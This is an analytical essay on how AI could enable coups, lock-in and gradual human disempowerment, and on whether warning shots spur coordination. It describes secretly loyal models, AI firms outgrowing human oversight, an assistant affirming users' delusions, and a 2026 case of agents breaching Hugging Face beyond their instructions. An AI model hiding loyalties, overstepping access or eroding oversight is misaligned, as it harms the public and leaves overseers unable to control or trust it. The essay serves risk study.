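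### How a small group could seize power with AI and keep it

A coup normally needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work, and identifies three risk factors.

AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. If a president replaced much of the army with robots that obeyed even the president's illegal orders, no soldier would be in a position to refuse.

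The loyalty could also be secret. A company's chief executive might have a model trained to seem helpful to everyone while covertly serving the chief executive. If the government and armed forces then adopted the model, it would still serve the chief executive. Such a model could pass the loyalty on to its successors if it helped build them.

Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts working on hacking, weapons design and political strategy while their opponents had nothing comparable. An intelligence explosion would make this more dangerous, because a lead of a few months could become enormous.

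Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so these arguments are about what could happen. Armed forces would first have to give AI systems control of many weapons, and engineers might discover and report a secret loyalty. But alignment, the usual remedy for dangerous AI, doesn't help here and could make a coup easier, because such a coup requires AI systems that reliably do what their owner wants.

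Davidson and colleagues mostly propose ways to prevent a few people from controlling the most capable systems without checks. For example, developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts could examine models for hidden loyalties, and companies could give several parts of government, rather than just one, access to powerful systems.

Lock-in requires the new rulers to keep power as well as take it. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides, the population rebelled or another country invaded. AI could protect a regime from each of these threats. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites. If machines did most of the work, a general strike would achieve little. AI systems could continue to enforce a dead ruler's wishes, and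 a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. A regime protected from only some of these threats might last for generations before falling.

Bostrom also mentions that a ruler who no longer needed people as workers or soldiers could kill much of the population without ruining the economy or risking a revolt. But he thinks the technology that made this possible would often weaken the motive, because the ruler could stay in power without killing anyone, and an automated economy could support everybody cheaply.

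A system for stabilising the world would give its controllers worldwide surveillance, the ability to suppress rival technologies and an authority that nobody could overrule. Anyone planning a permanent dictatorship would need the same powers. Even if the system were built for a good purpose, a coup leader would only have to capture it to gain them.

### When the cure is worse than the danger

Bostrom claims only that his hypothesis is an additional reason to develop capacities for surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of these capacities, because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Critics who accuse him of recommending a police state therefore go too far, but anyone who wants to act on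 his argument has to weigh the benefits against the disadvantages.

The result depends heavily on whether humanity could recover from the disaster that stabilisation is meant to prevent. Devastation, as Bostrom defines it, can be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, whereas a permanent tyranny is existential. Suppose the future is worth 100 units, a recoverable devastation would destroy 10 of them, and lock-in would destroy 95. If there is a 50% chance of devastation, a system that always prevents it saves 5 units on average. The system does more harm than good if it raises the chance of lock-in by more than about 5 percentage points. If the disaster would instead cause extinction and destroy all 100 units, the system would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of lock-in by more than about 53 points.

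People who care mainly about those alive today would give the devastation much more weight, since it could kill over a billion of them. The figures are invented, but they show why the worst kind of Type 1 vulnerability could justify measures that would be reckless against a milder one.

Surveillance might also be too inaccurate to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass murder, and a monitoring system correctly classifies 99.9% of people. It would miss eight of the plotters and wrongly flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter it caught. Eight bombs would be a horrific but limited disaster, whereas eight releases of a virus that could kill billions might end civilization. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every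 real plotter, but it might not accept imprisoning a thousand.

Another problem is who decides that an emergency exists. The people who control a surveillance system would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and they might have to keep the evidence secret because publishing it could help attackers. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool if people who would misuse it gained control.

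Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve the system's use, and could let officials see only the information they needed. He also argues that governments might build something worse in a panic after an attack, so a carefully designed system could reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on the safeguards lasting as long as the system does. Bostrom notes that even a system that worked as intended might inspire other systems without the same democratic protections.

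Some critics would question the hypothesis rather than the proposed remedy. Defences also improve, and a world with better vaccines and air filters is harder to devastate. The image of the urn obscures this by suggesting that each invention arrives on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, and against concentrating control of AI, applies here too. Bostrom accepts that the image is imperfect and that a world government could be a single point of failure. His remaining argument is that nobody knows whether defences will always arrive in time. That is true, but it supports preparing for a black ball more than it supports any particular form of control.

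Narrower measures have a much better balance of benefits and risks. Bostrom suggests a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Suppliers could check who their customers are, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens could vet their staff. These steps would make a biological attack harder without giving anyone the means to rule a country. Bostrom warns that they cover only some vulnerabilities and might protect the world only temporarily.

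## Competition that gradually erodes human control

Humanity could lose control of its future without war, accident or malice, if companies, governments and individuals each hand decisions to AI systems because those who refuse fall behind. No single act, such as a military attack or the release of an engineered virus, would have to start the process. Everyone involved could be acting reasonably, and most people could live comfortably for much of the process.

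### Evolution and multipolar traps

Bostrom made an early version of this argument in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argues that evolution favours whatever competes best, which need not include anything we value. In one of his scenarios, people have uploaded their minds to computers and replace parts of them with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently. The economy grows more sophisticated but eventually contains no conscious beings. In another scenario, minds that spend time on play and friendship lose out to minds that only work. In his view, under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes, because any group that held back alone would lose to its competitors.

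In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Competitors trying to maximise one thing can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Once some of them do, the others have to follow or drop out. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen such scenarios in Alexander's essay.

In one of them, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution. Every other farmer has the same reason to switch off, and if they all do, they are back to earning nothing.

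Alexander gives several reasons why competition hasn't yet destroyed everything people value. Sometimes there are resources to spare. Physical limits also constrain competition, since even the greediest employer has to let workers sleep. Companies often compete by giving customers what they want, and people can coordinate through governments and other institutions. He worries that technology will weaken these protections, for example because AI systems don't need sleep.

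*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness might win if people were only 95% selfish. That would not be enough in the lake example. If each farmer cares 5% as much about other people's losses as about their own, the $999 that their pollution costs the others counts for only about $50, far less than they save by not using a filter. If instead 5% of the farmers always use filters and the rest never do, the fifty who use filters lose $250 a month each while the polluters earn $50, so the kind farmers go bankrupt first. A little goodwill could achieve much more if the farmers used it to agree on a rule and report anyone who broke it.

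### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition of this kind could permanently disempower humanity even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their first premise is that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this.

The second premise explains why they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. This is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The third premise is that both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over the work:

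| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending | Money stops flowing mainly to workers, who then have less to spend as consumers |
| Culture | Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to disappear with those communities | AI systems can spread and sustain ideas that harm people |
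| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI supplies the revenue and does the administration and policing |

The best historical evidence for this premise comes from "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can act more independently of their people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Financial independence from citizens seems to make it easier for a government to ignore them, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

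Fourth, some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. A media company that earns money from addictive videos could use AI to find out what each viewer can't resist.

The fifth premise is that the three systems can make one another worse. Companies lobby the state that is usually expected to restrain them, and the tobacco industry spent decades influencing both policy and public attitudes. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem from one system to another. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, households can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

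Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence that all is well.

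*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. If mass unemployment led to riots and a financial crash, investors might stop paying for new data centres, and the loss of human control would stall long before it was complete. The result could still be a catastrophe, but of a different kind from the one these scenarios describe.

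### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes how this could happen in an economy. Technology companies start selling software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.

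The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Mining, construction, energy and manufacturing companies eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of these companies' workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing. The companies are also hard to sue, because cases under American-style competition law depend on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well.

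By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody is left.

Critch also tells versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, or in which banks automate to keep up, but the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking, and it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, shutting down or repairing one company's AI might make little difference while the competitive pressure remained.

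The story seems to need ordinary misalignment as well as competition, which is a weakness. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque sets of parameters left over from training. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would be unlikely to use up the air they breathe, and it would warn them if competitors were about to do so.

Competition could still make misalignment worse. Suppose a board reviews its AI system's decisions every week, and a rival that has stopped reviewing decisions wins contracts by answering in minutes. The board switches to monthly reviews, then yearly ones. It knows that the system's choices will drift a little further from what the board wants. It would prefer all boards to keep the weekly review, but it can't arrange this. Better alignment techniques would help because a system that drifted less would need less checking, so they may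 be a larger part of the remedy than the story suggests.

In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This figure is one researcher's judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote it in their paper but give no probability of their own.

### The race to the bottom over digital workers

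Bostrom and colleagues describe a race to the bottom over digital workers, in which the victims would be AI systems, if some of them have interests of their own. Suppose one country limits distressing work for such systems, which raises the cost of running them by 20%. Software is easy to move, so customers can switch to a data centre abroad much faster than a clothing company can move a factory. The country loses jobs and tax revenue, and its parliament repeals the law. Similarly, in one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence.

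Human workers have resisted races to the bottom by striking and voting. Digital workers might not be able to do either, so their protections could disappear without anyone powerful being worse off. Governments of large markets could ban services produced by mistreating digital workers, as some countries ban goods made with forced labour. Enforcing such a ban would require inspectors to tell whether an AI system was suffering, which nobody can do reliably.

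Protecting digital workers could also conflict with protecting human control. If AI systems have interests, it might be fair to pay them and let them own property, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets because such ownership could reduce people's influence.

### Whether owners, voters and regulators can keep control

People could own all the AI companies and receive the profits even if they did none of the work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough to keep people in control, because AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, and AI systems that reliably served their owners would not be rivals in the same sense.

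How much competition would hurt human owners depends on how much looking after human interests slows their growth. Suppose one group of owners spends 5% of its income on human needs and reinvests the rest, while its competitors reinvest everything. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the competitors have grown 10,000-fold, the first group has grown about 6,300-fold, leaving it somewhat behind but enormously rich. If careful supervision instead halves the group's growth rate, it grows only 100-fold, and its wealth relative to its competitors falls by 99%. Supervision that barely slows growth would therefore make gradual disempowerment much less likely. Even the first group, though, is safe only while governments protect its property.

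Most people own few shares and would have to rely on their votes. Voters who no longer work can still get a large share of public spending, as retired people in democracies do. But the state still needs the taxpayers, officials and soldiers that retired people live among, many of whom are their children. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Honest AI advisers could warn politicians that they were losing control. But a warning doesn't get anyone out of a multipolar trap, since every farmer at the lake already knows that the water is dirty. The warning would be most useful if a few large states could act on it together.

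Another objection is that living standards have risen alongside competition for two centuries. Machines took over weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines replaced people only in narrow tasks, whereas AI may do nearly all cognitive work better than people. The reply is fair because the historical record covers only economies that needed human labour. That limited record also makes their theory hard to test before the change has happened.

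Regulation has ended many races to the bottom within countries, and Critch cites research showing that competition can also produce races to the top. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may end up weaker than countries whose people have less influence. Stopgaps can still be valuable if they last long enough for states to negotiate something better.

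### Attempts to measure the erosion

The largest measurement of disempowerment so far concerns individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Losing a skill, such as the ability to navigate by the stars after coming to rely on GPS, doesn't by itself count as disempowerment.

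One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test because the scale has only four levels.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In many of these, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted or had a divine identity. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Some users sent messages that the assistant had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

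Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also gave the conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train assistants on these ratings to please customers could make the problem worse.

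The study is good evidence that some people already hand personal decisions to AI, but it shows little about whether institutions are doing the same. To connect the two, Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. The study doesn't test this, and two of its four authors also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

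*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for a person who relies on an AI adviser:

disempowerment = value attainable alone − expected value with the adviser

Both values use the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have achieved 60 units alone and can now expect 45, the index is 15. People whose goals have stayed the same can still lose power if they become less able to achieve those goals without the adviser. The paper is purely theoretical, and applying the index to real people would require estimating how their lives would have gone without AI.

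*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models the "time to irreversibility" for institutions under different policies. It assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, with a separate rate of 9% for skills lost through disuse. At 8% a year, half the capacity is gone in a little over eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15%, at which losing half would take from about 23 years to about four. The assumed rates come from research on other matters, such as how much knowledge organisations lose when they outsource work, so the model is not evidence of how fast any government is losing capacity now.

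Kulveit and colleagues list figures that would be more informative, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These would measure how much people delegate, but not whether they could take the work back.

### The working scale and the point of no return

The working scale was designed for events, so it fits this process badly. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. In relative disempowerment, nobody has to die and output grows, so a count of deaths and dollars would show no harm for decades. The outcome could then belong in the existential band without passing through the medium or global one. Accumulative risk differs because its repeated shocks end in a visible collapse.

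Greaves's definition has a similar difficulty when applied one year at a time. Suppose the future is worth 100 units, and each of fifty years of delegation reduces that by 2. Each year's loss is far below 50% of the original value, but together the losses destroy everything. The definition covers this case only if the whole process counts as one event, and people living through it wouldn't know how far it would go.

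Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, people who have little influence at one moment are not permanently disempowered if they still have a realistic way to regain control. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on AI could return to human staff fairly quickly while the former staff were still available. Thirty years later, it might first have to train people who could teach the work. The supply of trained people could start to shrink even before AI can do the work, if students stop training for careers they expect to disappear.

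Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open research problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces the decline in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. In Critch's story, governments could stop the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them for survival.

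The process could also become irreversible for each country acting alone well before it becomes irreversible for the world. A government that restored human control on its own might lose its industry and military strength to its rivals, but if all the major powers did so together, none would fall behind. At that stage the danger is still a coordination failure, which an agreement could end. An agreement would come too late once the automated economy can defend itself or people can't survive without it.

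## Whether smaller catastrophes lead to better coordination

A warning shot is a smaller catastrophe or near miss that alerts people to the danger of a larger one. It helps with coordination only if four conditions hold. People have to notice it. They have to attribute it to the right cause, since a government that blames a foreign enemy for the actions of runaway AI agents will prepare for the wrong danger. They have to see it as evidence that something worse could happen, not as a freak event. And they have to respond with action that binds rivals, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

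Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of meeting these four conditions are 90%, 80%, 70% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones are met. The chance that a warning shot succeeds is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 15%. Making the first three conditions certain would raise it to only 30%, about the same as doubling the chance of meeting the last one to 60%.

### Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis

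The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. Nobody doubted the cause, and many scientists and politicians expected a future war with far more bombs. In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violations, with no state able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto, and the talks failed. Soviet leaders had responded to Hiroshima by speeding up their own bomb programme, which produced a successful test in 1949.

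The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 killed very few people. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline between their capitals and, together with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty is still in force. The crisis wasn't its only cause, since talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 and the public was already alarmed about radioactive fallout. The treaty also didn't stop the two countries from building thousands more nuclear weapons.

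The deadlier event therefore produced the weaker response. In 1946, one side would have had to give up an advantage before it could trust the other. The 1963 treaty didn't require this of either side, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that alarm is not enough to make rivals coordinate unless there is something they can verify. Verification may be harder for AI, since a training run leaves no fallout for rivals to detect. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

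### From the July breach to the White House accord

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the closest thing to a warning shot that AI has produced. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later incident report. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents at the end of the month.

People noticed the breach quickly but disagreed about its meaning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported on 27 July that an expert disputed whether the breach supported the OpenAI chief executive's claim. (The "singularity" is roughly the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow.)

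By 19 August, the leading companies seemed to have slowed down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared them to racing drivers behind a safety car, but noted that no formal agreement required them to stay there. The White House planned to vet the most capable models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed it. In an open letter, employees of AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", or limiting how fast the most capable models improve.

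The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon warned the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive then took up the idea of pacing AI development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, clearly treats the breach as a sample of something worse. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, a global catastrophe on the working scale. He also rejects the view that the breach was one company's failure, and asks every developer to act as if it had happened to them. He proposes three steps:

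1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

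Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Several other AI chief executives also called for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. That same month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Like the hotline of 1963, it could help one government explain that an intrusion was an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

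The breach accounts for only part of this. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes an earlier proposal by Anthropic for a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause development, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Hassabis's plan appeared on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Amodei's September essay also argues for pacing because AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. The breach probably strengthened existing proposals and made it easier for executives to support them in public.

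### What had changed by December 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the company released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post that collects criticism of Amodei.

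Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, says Anthropic had also taken voluntary steps towards the law he wants. It postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

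The table separates these responses by how firmly they bind anyone:

| Response | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence | Statement | No agreed limit |
| OpenAI's September pause | Voluntary step | OpenAI has since released new frontier models |
| Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary step | Lasts until January at the earliest |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary step | At work in Anthropic, allowed in some form at OpenAI |
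| Government screening before release | Voluntary partnership | No requirement to take part |
| White House accord | Voluntary joint commitment | Signed, but unenforceable |
| US–China incident channel | Agreement between governments | No limit on development |
| Amodei's speed limit on AI-led research | Proposed law | Not enacted |
| Moratorium on new data centres | Bill in Congress | Not enacted |

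TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes the screening arrangement, in which intelligence agencies examine models that developers choose to submit. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* covers the moratorium bill, which dates from June, before the breach. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may improve the prospects for such laws. One executive told NDTV that limits on data centres still probably would not slow leading models soon, because enough capacity to last through 2028 was already under construction.

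None of the new responses legally requires a rival to slow down. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on frontier models, but all three passed them before the breach became public. Those laws require plans and reports but don't limit the speed of development. On the evidence so far, the incidents of 2026 met the first condition fully, the next two in part, and the last one hardly at all.

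#### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei wants a federal law with five elements, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally. Government agencies or approved third parties would test models and could block dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would be mandatory. After training a model, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successor. Regulators could stop training or deployment beyond certain capability levels if the safeguards were inadequate.

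The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up the next round of research. Anthropic already imposes one on itself, but it exempts safety work and lasts only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei would put into law. One would expect this gap if the company would accept a long wait only when its competitors had to accept it too.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The proposal would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing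 among ten equally likely continuations.

A shared number would make it easier to see whether a rival was keeping to an agreement. But perplexity depends on the text used for the test, so companies would have to agree on the text as well. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

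OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This is the assurance game problem, and published measurements could help.

#### How much time a slowdown could buy

Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. In his September essay, he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

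ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about what the United States could do alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new releases, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might not shrink much. This weakens the claim that any restraint would give China the lead, but it doesn't answer Lifland, because even 14 months is far short of many years. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard alignment is, which information about China can't settle.

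### What researchers and the public want

Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says the participants had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred to keep the current pace.

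In total, about 55% wanted development to slow down or pause. Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample of all AI researchers, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the survey doesn't establish that a majority of the field agrees. It also can't show that the July breach changed anyone's mind, because the same people didn't answer the question before the breach.

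The largest group of researchers, 37.9%, named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% named structural effects such as economic disruption and the concentration of power. Fewer chose misalignment, although the most prominent incident of the year involved agents that exceeded their instructions. The researchers may be right about the relative dangers. But people who mainly fear malicious use may support different rules from people who mainly fear the systems themselves, so general support for slowing down can hide disagreement about what an agreement should restrict.

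The American public seems to hold similar views about speed. The September CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by NDTV found that 73% thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society.

### Competition law

Antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together, even if they want to. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and the European Union has a similar rule. If two companies agreed not to train larger models before June, their customers would get better products later than they would have under competition, so a court could treat the deal like an agreement between manufacturers to restrict output. American law allows heavy fines, prison sentences for executives, and damages of three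 times the customers' losses.

Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that forbade its engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The usual argument for pacing AI development is similar. The companies could answer that they were setting safety standards, which courts often tolerate, but a joint limit on speed would be harder to defend than a joint method of testing.

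The law is much less of an obstacle when a company acts alone. Anthropic can postpone a training run, and OpenAI can publish its measurements. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a law that would restrict all of them. This helps explain why the responses of 2026 are largely separate voluntary steps and appeals for legislation.

Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants governments to facilitate discussions and perhaps grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reports that the United States and the EU are considering exceptions for sharing information and delaying development.

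An exemption has to be narrow enough to prevent ordinary collusion. Letting companies exchange test results but not prices or launch dates would be fairly safe, though pacing largely requires them to coordinate dates. A law that imposed a waiting period on everyone would avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making agreements with one another. But the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and shut others out, and that it contains no safeguards against the officials who enforce it.

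### When a catastrophe makes coordination harder

A disaster large enough to frighten every government may damage the institutions that would have to respond. If a botnet disabled much of the internet, investigators would lose many of the tools they need to trace it, and leaders would have to negotiate while hospitals and banks were failing. Very small incidents are easy to dismiss, as Amodei acknowledges about the July breach, which hurt nobody and cost little. The most useful warning shots may be medium-sized accidents, but nobody can choose how large an accident will be.

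Fear can also deepen mistrust. TechRadar reports that by 14 September China was calling the American proposals for pacing a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's plan gives Chinese officials some reason for this view, because it combines safety cooperation with continued controls on chip exports. Hospodářské noviny asks how long the West would have had, if American agents had instead attacked Chinese infrastructure, to explain that the attack was a mistake.

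Finally, a warning shot shows what a technology can do. Military planners who read about the breach learned that a large group of agents can break into a company without being told to, and some planners may want such agents. The bombing of Hiroshima had this effect on Soviet leaders. Companies may also try to lead on safety by staying at the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example encourages its rivals both to adopt better practices and to race.

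A company that loses business after reporting an incident has a reason to hide the next one. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem if regulators can detect concealed incidents. Without mandatory reporting, few reported incidents could mean that systems have become safer or that companies are hiding more incidents.

### Failures that give no warning

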